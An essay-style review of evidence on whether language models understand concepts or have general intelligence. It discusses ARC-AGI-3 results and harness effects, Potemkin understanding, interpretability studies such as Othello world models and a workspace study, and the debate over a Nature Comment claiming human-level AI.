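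ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and rely on ideas such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity. ARC Prize deliberately made the 110 games it keeps private different from the 25 it has published, so that practising on the public games helps less.

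The scoring follows Chollet's emphasis on efficiency. For each level a system completes, ARC Prize divides the number of moves in a human baseline by the number the system took, and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that takes 20 scores 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more in the overall score.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept those that at least two people finished, so a typical person may well fail some of the games. The baseline for each level is also fairly demanding, because it comes only from people who completed that level.

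When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day. In one run with the second harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark.

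Half a year earlier, *ARC-AGI-3* had said that machines were still far from highly efficient adaptation, at least of the kind that produces major innovations. The ARC Prize Foundation had also expected that AI systems would still need far more moves than people even after they could finish the games. It now reports that once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

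Counting moves measures only the experience a player gains during the game. Chollet's definition of intelligence also includes what the player had beforehand, and a language model has had an enormous amount of training. People have a lifetime of experience and what they inherit from evolution, and nobody knows how to measure the two on a common scale. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore strong evidence that it learns unfamiliar games in few moves, but weaker evidence about its intelligence as Chollet defines it.

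### The model or the whole system?

GPT-6 Astra received both scores on the same set of private games. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

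The two headline figures come from runs with different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With reasoning switched off, it still scored 96.7% with the adapter, so the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

News reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the older model used the Standard harness, and that TNW had printed the same comparison. With that same harness, the newer model scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

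Van Duijn and colleagues ask whether a claim about cognition should be about the model, the system built around it, or that system together with its environment. Removing the harness entirely wouldn't isolate the model's own ability, because some software has to show the model the game and pass on its moves. The Standard harness also isn't obviously fairer for comparing the model with the human players, who had no notepad but could remember what they were thinking one move earlier.

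A harness can, however, contain part of the solution. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to write harnesses with three of the public games in mind, then tried these harnesses on other games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that when a game suits a strategy written by people, the strategy can make up for what the model lacks.

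If a harness helps on tasks that its designers didn't have in mind, the system as a whole has the ability, and anyone who wants to predict the system's effects should test all of it, since that is what people will use. If the harness helps only on tasks like those its designers studied, some of the ability belongs to the designers. The adapter that GPT-6 Astra used manages long conversations of any kind, and it raised the score across the private set, so crediting the system seems right. Keeping the games private doesn't rule out that a developer trained a model on many similar ones, though. ARC Prize doesn't claim that the model is an AGI, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

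### Exams written for people

Davis's and Mitchell's worry about tests designed for people still applies when the questions are new. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version of it.

A teacher can't check whether a student would correctly identify every possible poem as a haiku or not. A few questions are enough, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake when defining haikus, writing them and judging other people's.

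An interpretation of a concept labels each string of text relevant to the concept, including possible definitions and examples, as valid or invalid. A keystone set is a smallest set of these strings that only the correct interpretation, among all those people might hold, labels without error. A person who labels every string in the set correctly therefore understands the concept.

A language model's interpretation comes from its own set, *F*ₗ. If *F*ₗ is the same as *F*ₕ, the exam works for models too. But *F*ₗ may include a function that agrees with *f\** on every keystone and differs from it elsewhere. A model with that interpretation passes the exam but misunderstands the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the same name.

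"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that human exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand things as people do. This condition is slightly stronger than the argument needs. If a model misunderstood haikus in ways no person would, the exam would still catch it as long as each of those misunderstandings led to a wrong answer on at least one keystone question. But exam writers choose questions with human mistakes in mind, so there is no reason to expect those questions to catch every mistake that only a model would make.

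To find out whether this happens, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, generate an example that met certain conditions, and edit something so that it did or didn't fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

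One test measured incoherence by having a model write an example or a non-example of a concept and separately asking it which of the two it wrote. Another test needed no human graders. When a model answered an MMLU question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and later grade its own answers. If an answer and its grade disagree, one of them must be wrong, so the disagreements should give a lower bound on how often the model misunderstands.

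| Measure | Reported rate, all models | Range across models | Share of cases that went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.66 | about 28% |
| Generating an example | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.62 | 40% |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 | 40% |
| Incoherence | 0.22 | 0.03 to 0.64 | 11% |
| Disagreement with its own answers | 0.62 | 0.36 to 0.86 | 31% |

The reported rates for classifying, incoherence and self-grading are double the actual error rates, so that a model guessing between two options would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger. It also mistakenly halves the rates for generating and editing, which were never doubled.

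The post's main objection, which is stronger, is that students often memorise a definition without being able to use it, so a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding even in people. The study has no human comparison group to settle this. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. They also tried requiring several correct classifications as well as the definition, which improved later results only modestly. But to count as understanding the concept in that check, a model had to get ten further questions right, and even a model that answers 90% of questions correctly would do so only about a third of the time.

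The post's author would have liked to see human results, but guesses that people would err less than 20 to 30% of the time. That is plausible for simple concepts like rhyme but less obvious for game theory. The psychology examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, which is a strange source for clear cases of a bias.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 scored by far the worst on incoherence, but when grading their own answers they had two of the three lowest rates of disagreement. This is surprising because both tests measure how often a model contradicts itself, so the same models should do badly on both. Either the tests measure different things or at least one of them is unreliable. A model can also contradict itself through a single slip. In one of the study's examples, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and later marked that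 answer wrong. A person who understood family trees could make the same grading mistake.

The formal argument seems right, and it doesn't depend on the measured rates. Good exam results are evidence of understanding in people because of what we know about people, but the same results in a model need support from other tests. The rates are weaker evidence. They show that several models from 2024 and early 2025 often failed to use concepts they could define, so their functional understanding of those concepts was patchy. But the models were right more often than wrong, and a model is very unlikely to write a correct example that meets several conditions by luck.

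### Rules without examples

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence on the other side, from an experiment with invented languages. It tests the claim that everything a language model produces comes from superficial patterns, such as which words tend to appear near each other. This is a strong version of an idea that Bender and others made famous in 2021.

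The researchers described the rules of fictional languages in ordinary English and gave no examples. The rules combined features that are rare or unknown in real languages, so the familiar continuation was often wrong. A model that only copied common patterns should therefore break the rules. They tested each rule 50 times on five models, counting Qwen with and without step-by-step reasoning as two, and varied the wording of most prompts to make sure one lucky phrasing didn't explain the results.

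Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most were clearly followed by most of the models. Some outputs exactly matched the answer key for a difficult translation. Llama, which was trained only to predict text and not to follow instructions, moved less strongly in the right direction than the others did.

Zimmerman and colleagues call this an existence proof, because some clear successes are enough to show that models can sometimes act on what an instruction means when common word patterns point the other way. They say it isn't evidence of understanding like a person's, and these are initial results from a subset of their rules. The finding is also compatible with the Potemkin results, since a model can form an abstract rule from a description and still fail to apply it in many cases, much as system B solves only half of the new problems.

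### Failures that mislead

Most of the doubts so far concern machines that pass, but people can also be wrong about machines that fail, because a bad result may come from the format of the test. The psychologist Chaz Firestone has applied the distinction between competence and performance to comparisons of people and machines. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, build on his work and complain that AI researchers use the distinction almost only to discount successes.

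The assumption that a failure always shows the lack of an ability has been called "auxiliary oversight". In grammar tests, for example, researchers can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, or they can directly measure the probability it assigns to each sentence. Models often do better on the direct measure, which suggests that they can track grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

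People beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback on the task. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had faced.

Performance also depends on how much time a model has for computation. An experimental model that repeats an internal calculation before answering had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the ____ "were too big". After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

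This kind of defence could excuse any failure, so each case needs its own evidence. One disputed case involves letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO should become if ABC becomes ABE. Models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles, but did worse when Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap.

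Difficulty with counting could explain why the models fail these letter puzzles, but applying a familiar relation to an unfamiliar order is arguably part of what the puzzles test. A fair check would remove the counting, for instance by numbering the letters, and leave the analogy as hard as before. If the models then succeeded, counting was the obstacle. Whatever the cause, the failure matters to anyone who wants to use the model on such puzzles today.

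Another mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a success because the machine's method isn't the human one. A model that had learned a general procedure for addition could add, even if people use a different procedure, but a model that only looked up memorised sums could not, because it would fail on new ones. Studying a model's internals can help to tell the two apart, and so can testing it on a few sums too long to have been memorised.

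*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the related habit of judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for it. A researcher may expect near-perfect grammar from a model before crediting it with competence, while treating people's mistakes as slips. The Potemkin study runs this risk because it assumes, without testing, that people who can define a concept can also use it.

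### Combining many tests

If single benchmarks are unreliable, researchers might average many of them. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, that many separate measurements should give a better estimate of an ability than any single one. Averaging reduces independent errors, such as wrongly marked answers. It works less well for contamination, which raises scores on most public benchmarks at once. It also can't correct for the test setting, since models that recognise a test may behave differently outside it.

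Kearns uses statistics to look for the abilities behind the scores. When researchers apply factor analysis, a method psychologists use on people, to language models, they tend to find one dominant general ability. Kearns thinks this mostly reflects the model's size. Similarly, if someone tested children between five and fifteen on reading, running and arithmetic, all the scores would rise together, and the "general ability" behind them would largely be age. Computer scientists have a rival method that condenses a model's scores on many benchmarks into a few numbers and uses them to predict its results on new tasks. Kearns thinks the most important of these numbers is again mostly a stand-in for size. He also objects that the method ignores measurement error and fits the particular benchmarks too closely.

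His own model combines the two, so that size influences a set of abilities and the abilities influence the scores, with some error. On results from a large public leaderboard, it described the data better than ordinary factor analysis did. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than the computer scientists' method. This second result is the kind of evidence construct validity requires. If an estimate of "mathematical ability" predicts results on mathematics tests that weren't used to produce it, it measures something beyond the original questions.

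Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose giving up on measuring intelligence altogether. They compare models' scores on the first two ARC tests with their results on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and on practical tasks such as answering questions. The models that did best on ARC were often not the best elsewhere. This counts against treating an ARC score as a measure of usefulness. However, votes also reward a pleasant style, so disagreement with them isn't necessarily a fault in ARC.

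They propose measuring generality instead, by how well a model does across a wide range of tasks and how its success falls as the tasks get harder. Two models can have the same average even if one fails only at the hardest tasks and the other fails at some easy ones. But their formula for generality is sensible only for models with similar overall success. It rewards success within a narrow band of difficulty, so a model that could do only the easiest tasks would count as more general than one that could do nearly everything. The average also depends on which tasks are included and how much each counts. Systems A and B do equally well on a test where 80% of the problems are familiar, but perform very differently at a firm where 10% are, so anyone who claims a system is general has to say which tasks they mean.

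## Can evidence from inside a model show that it understands?

Systems A and B both scored 90% on the physics test, although A could solve new problems and B mostly remembered old ones. In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière sees such cases as a hard limit on what behaviour can show about intelligence. People and machines may do equally well on a task by very different means, and we can't tell from the score alone which means a machine used. He wants researchers to stop pursuing high scores and work out which mechanisms produce them.

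Behavioural tests may be less limited than he suggests, because further tests can sometimes separate rival explanations. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a dispute over false-belief tests. In one test, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to work out what this person believes is inside. GPT-3.5 could pass tests like this, but it often failed when the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed a detail, such as by making the bag transparent. Perhaps the model was repeating a familiar story without tracking anybody's beliefs. Or perhaps it tracked beliefs but missed that people can see through a transparent bag. When other researchers spelled out facts like this in the prompt, many of the errors went away. That favours the second explanation, though not decisively, because the extra sentence also makes the right answer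 easier to guess. Looking inside the model is a more direct way to find out whether it tracks beliefs.

### Reading a model's activity and changing it

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which pass through a series of layers. Each layer changes the numbers, and the last one turns them into a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. The numbers a text produces in each layer are called activations. Researchers can record all of them and overwrite any of them, which neuroscientists can't do with a living brain.

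Probing means reading a variable off the activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents the language of a passage:

1. They run the model on many passages, some of them in Spanish, and save the activations from one layer.
2. They label each set of activations "Spanish" or "not Spanish".
3. They train a separate, much simpler program, the probe, to guess the label from the activations alone.
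4. They check whether the probe guesses correctly on new passages.

A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "Spanish" if the total is above some threshold. If a probe this simple is accurate, the layer contains information about the language in an easily usable form.

Even when a probe finds information inside a model, the model may not use it. Similarly, you can judge a car's speed from the noise of its engine, but muffling the engine wouldn't slow the car. Researchers may also mislabel what a probe detects. A probe trained on texts about politicians may detect politics, or people, unless researchers choose the comparison texts carefully.

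In an intervention, researchers change the model's activations and watch the output. They might replace the pattern for Spanish with the pattern for French and let the remaining layers run. If the model then names a French author where it would have named a Spanish one, it was using that pattern to choose the author. A probe can't show this, because it doesn't change the model's behaviour. Researchers should also try a random change of the same size, since any large enough disturbance can alter an answer.

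### A model trained only on Othello moves

The best-known small case began in 2022 with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

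In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of Othello moves. The model reliably produced legal moves, although it never received the rules or a picture of the board. According to Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers tested for memorisation by leaving out of the training data all the games that followed one particular opening, about a quarter of the possible games. The model's moves were legal in those games too.

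Linear probes did badly at reading the board from the activations, but more complicated probes had an error rate as low as 1.7%. Li and colleagues then altered the activations so that, according to the probe, a disc had changed colour. The model responded with moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is hard to explain if the model relied only on which moves usually come next, because the list of past moves had not changed. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes the result as confirmation that the model's record of the board helps cause its moves.

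The need for complicated probes left some doubt about whether the model explicitly represents the board. A complicated probe might compute the board from other information in the model, much as a meteorologist can find jet streams in a climate simulation that has no variable for them. Nanda and colleagues, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), removed most of this doubt by looking for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". Linear probes could then read the board almost perfectly, and simple arithmetic on the activations was enough to control the model's moves. Yuan and Søgaard, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), extended the work to seven language models. They reported up to 99% accuracy in linking the models' internal features to the board without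 labelled examples, and found that the models had learned similar features.

However, Nanda and colleagues found hints that the model relies less on its record of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. A later analysis found many narrow rules in the model, such as one that updates the record of certain squares only when somebody plays A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied.

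So the model tracks the board, but it seems to do so partly with a large collection of tricks. Functional understanding and a collection of tricks are harder to distinguish in a real network than in a definition, because tricks that each work only locally can together produce a record of the board that works in unfamiliar games. Othello is also a small, closed world, and a model that can track 64 squares may not be able to track anything as open-ended as a court case.

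### Orbits without gravity

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton's law of gravity explained why the orbits have that shape, as well as why there are tides and why apples fall. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) tests whether a model trained on planets' paths had learned Newtonian mechanics.

The researchers test a model by giving it a small amount of information about a new task and observing how it extrapolates. A model organised around Newton's law should extrapolate in line with that law when the task is to predict forces. This model predicted the planets' paths very accurately, but it did not tend to extrapolate in line with Newton's law. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its force predictions, they got a nonsensical law.

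This test is itself behavioural, but unlike an ordinary benchmark, it uses a new task to examine how a model succeeds at an old one. It revealed a gap that accurate predictions had hidden, which is some evidence against Millière's view that researchers have to look at mechanisms directly.

The two cases probably differ because of what each task requires. A model can hardly produce legal Othello moves reliably without something equivalent to the board, but it can extend an ellipse without representing any force. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a model won't learn a distinction that never helps it predict. More data of the same kind may not help. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the forces did not appear even after training on 20 billion tokens (units of data). It attributes what such models learn to their inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution that their design and training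 favour. If that is right, a differently designed model might learn the law from the same orbits.

### Concepts a model could put into words

In July 2026 Anthropic published a much larger study of its own commercial models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so.

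The researchers first measured how a small change to one layer's activations would alter the final layer, both at that point in the text and later on. A grid of numbers called a Jacobian matrix describes this effect. They averaged the matrix over a thousand texts so that it would reflect what the model is generally ready to output rather than what it happens to output in one text. Multiplying a layer's activations by the average matrix, and then applying the model's usual last step, gives a ranked list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lists from the middle layers include "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

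They then replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with an unstated middle step like this, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 70% of trials. Swapping the middle concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then works out the number of legs. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the pattern for "spider" already contains a bit of "8" and the swap changes the answer directly.

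They also replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" while it answered several questions. The same swap changed its answers about the capital, language and continent to China's. This could not happen in Block's lookup table. The result comes close to what functional understanding requires, because several uses of a concept depend on one representation. But across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked worst for numbers. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the method may not capture how the model represents them.

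The study also illustrates why finding a representation inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. When the model processed Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the lists about equally often in four kinds of task. After the researchers swapped it for "French", the model said that the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. A probe would have found "Spanish" in all four tasks, although the model used that representation in only two of them.

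Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to a global workspace. In the neuroscientific theory of that name, many specialised processes in the brain run unconsciously, and a piece of information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to the other processes. The representations account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. When the researchers suppressed the most active ones, the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. Under the heaviest suppression, it failed almost all the questions that had an unstated middle step.

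The researchers claim that the model has several of the functions of conscious access, meaning that information is available for report and reasoning. They don't claim that it has the full architecture that the theory ascribes to the brain, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. *J-Space*, Hugging Face's outside explanation of the work, likewise concludes that the study does not show whether Claude has experiences. Suppressing the workspace made the model's accounts of its own experience more mechanical, but it had the same effect on its descriptions of other people's experiences. The change may therefore reflect a style of writing more than any inner life.

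The method is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token. Some of its lists make no sense to the researchers, and they can't predict which tasks will depend on the workspace. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains comments that Anthropic invited from outsiders. In it, Neel Nanda, who also led the later Othello work, replicates some of the findings on an open model.

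### Grading understanding by its mechanism

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to grade understanding. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how things are connected, and distinguish three kinds, from the most basic to the most advanced:

- **Conceptual understanding:** one representation connects the many forms in which a thing can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet had a pattern that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers fixed it at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model claimed to be the bridge.
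- **State-of-the-world understanding:** the model links representations into facts and, as in Othello, may update them when the situation changes.
- **Principled understanding:** the model replaces many memorised facts with a compact procedure that produces them.

Their main example of principled understanding is a tiny model that Nanda and others trained to do addition that wraps round at 113, as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. At first the model memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. The training penalised large internal weights, which favoured a compact method over memorising sums.

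The researchers found that the model treats each number as a turn around a circle, so 55 becomes 55/113 of a full turn. It combines two turns using the formula cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* and the matching formula for sines. A turn of 126/113 ends in the same place as a turn of 13/113, so the wrapping needs no separate step. The model then scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angle from that place. On a single circle, neighbouring answers get almost the same score, with 13 scoring 1 and 14 scoring about 0.998. The model therefore uses five circles, on which the same number makes turns of different sizes, and only the right answer scores highly on all five.

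The evidence that this network learned a general method instead of a list of answers is exceptionally clear, but the model can do nothing else. It couldn't add hours on an ordinary clock, which wrap round at 12, because all its training sums wrapped round at 113. A mechanism can therefore reach the highest grade and still be very narrow.

Large models are messier. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the total at roughly 92 while others work out the last digit, and together they give 95. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms running in parallel with little central control. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's subject can outweigh it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than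 a valid one that all apples are fruits. A good mechanism inside a model therefore may not determine its next answer, so anyone who wants to rely on the model still has to test how often the mechanism does.

Beckmann and Queloz also thought that language models were weaker at discovering new principles after training, and cited the ARC puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against this, though the scores don't show what mechanism produced them.

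### Objections to looking inside

Some sceptics think there is little to find inside language models, because developers train them mainly to predict the next word. Keller and Eisenmann reply that this misunderstands optimisation, since a simple goal can require complicated means. The Othello model is a good example, because it was trained only to predict the next move.

A more serious difficulty is that researchers also have to interpret the mechanisms they find. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. The first linear probes for Othello failed partly because the researchers had guessed the wrong categories. The Golden Gate Bridge pattern was found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that can also find apparently meaningful patterns in networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. Interventions help, because a wrong interpretation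 will usually predict the wrong change in the output. But researchers are then using behaviour to check what they found inside, so inspection can't replace behavioural tests.

People credit one another with understanding without inspecting anybody's brain, so a critic could fairly ask why machines should face a stricter standard. One answer, from the argument about Potemkin understanding, is that people know much more about how other people go wrong than about how models do. Inspecting a model can supply some of that missing knowledge. However, it would be unfair to deny that a model understands just because its mechanisms are untidy, since people use shortcuts too. Beckmann and Queloz answer that people can override their shortcuts and look for a simpler, more unified explanation. Testers could check whether models also do this, for example by giving them problems on which a tempting shortcut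 fails.

Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness can accept all these findings and still deny that any model understands. Whether the findings bear on consciousness depends on the theory of consciousness. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, hold that being conscious of something is its entry into the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". They call the Claude study a landmark in consciousness research, but warn that the model has no body, no lasting memory of events and little of the feedback that sustains activity in the brain. Other theories tie consciousness to the brain's biology or physical structure. Gurnee and colleagues accept that their experiments are irrelevant to those theories, because they studied only the model's computations. Searle would also consider any future discovery about what a program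 computes irrelevant.

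## Do today's models already have general intelligence?

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, argued that language models already have general intelligence if people judge them by their behaviour, as they judge one another. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks wrote it with the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. Critics objected almost at once, and *Nature* later published two letters disputing the argument. Chen and colleagues seem not to have answered either letter in print.

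### The argument from breadth and depth

Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities. Breadth means ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. They judge how much is sufficient from clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't, however good they are at sums. Any exact threshold would be arbitrary, according to the passages quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

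Their argument is roughly this:

1. People infer that other humans have general intelligence from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving.
2. The same standard should apply to machines.
3. By that standard, current language models show enough breadth and depth.
4. So current language models have general intelligence.

No single test is decisive for them, because evidence accumulates. Erika Johnson, who summarised the Comment for the University of California San Diego, lists three tiers of it:

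- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models meet the Turing-test and expert levels. They don't think the superhuman level is necessary, since very few people reach it. For the same reason they don't require a machine to be free of errors or to master every field.

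They add that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for the models. This is true, but weak evidence is enough for people because someone who has some of the relevant abilities usually has the others. That may not hold for a model.

### The objections they answer

One objection is that intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated with them only by radio. They also point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story, in a comment at Daily Nous, says their reply fits badly with the informal definition they start from, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, the alien may be intelligent without meeting the definition.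 Melanie Mitchell likewise doubts that cognitive and physical abilities separate cleanly. Packing a suitcase, for example, seems to take both.

Hawking grew up with a working body, so his case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement but not that it can develop without movement. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* stresses that infants learn through touch, movement and imitation, and that abstract reasoning later builds on this. Chen and colleagues could answer that a machine's history doesn't matter if it ends up with the same abilities.

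Tests can show whether it does end up with them. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one contributor describes asking models to draw a possum with its body parts labelled. They drew the animal fairly well, but the label "ear" might point to a foot. The contributor blamed the models' lack of experience outside text. Another, who works in computer vision, suspected instead that developers had added the vision components late, and expected models to pass this test within one to three years.

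Chen and colleagues accept that current models don't form independent goals and typically act only when a user sets a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. Will Conner, also commenting at Daily Nous, replies that a *generally* intelligent system plausibly has to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively.

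This reply conflates setting smaller goals to complete a task with having ultimate goals that nobody assigned. A model trying to rescue a failing software project has to set itself many smaller goals, and testers can measure how well it does that. Whether general intelligence requires unassigned ultimate goals depends on what the term means, and no test result will settle that question.

The "stochastic parrot" objection is that models merely recombine patterns from their training data. As Johnson describes it, this implies that models must fail on truly new problems, so their results on olympiads, which set new problems, count against it. Some critics at Leiter Reports make a narrower claim, that models can interpolate between examples they have seen but can't extrapolate beyond them. Another contributor answers that this distinction is hard to apply to a model whose inputs vary in a huge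 number of ways. Suppose a new case has 1,000 independent features, and each has a 99% chance of falling within the range in the training data. The chance that all of them do is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Almost every new case would then count as extrapolation, including easy ones.

Critics also say that models lack a world model, an inner representation of how things are and how they work. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. That is a demanding test, and the model trained on planetary orbits would probably fail it, because it extrapolated badly when asked about forces. But Chen and colleagues are defining something internal by its effects on behaviour. Ali Hasan points out at Daily Nous that this conflicts with Searle's Chinese Room argument, which Chen and colleagues don't address.

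Models also state falsehoods confidently, and Chen and colleagues answer that people have false memories and biases too. Elisa Freschi objects that models make completely different types of mistake from people. Another commenter says that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge runs out, while a model's errors are unpredictable. That difference matters to anyone who relies on the answers. Testers can measure it by asking a model how confident it is and checking how often it is right at each level of confidence.

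Finally, children learn from far fewer examples than language models do. Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took one. That is true of chess skill, but by Chollet's definition of intelligence, the faster learner may still be more intelligent.

### Should the same behaviour count equally for a machine?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin accepts that people judge one another by behaviour, but he thinks they also use what they know about its origin. A shopper can tell at a glance that the fruit in a grocery shop grew on a plant. If she knew that the shop might stock convincing imitations, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, someone who knows that engineers built a system to produce humanlike text has reason to demand more evidence from it than from a person.

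This is a good reply to the claim that using different standards is mere bias. But it doesn't show that models lack intelligence, because the shopper could still find out by cutting the fruit open or tasting it. When another commenter asks Maudlin whether any performance could be good enough by itself, he says no, because of Block's lookup table. He adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe. But that assumes language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

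In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody has an explanation of human behaviour that makes intelligence unnecessary, but he says there is one for a language model, because engineers know that it works by statistically optimised prediction of the next token. In his view, establishing that a model has general intelligence would take evidence that this mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

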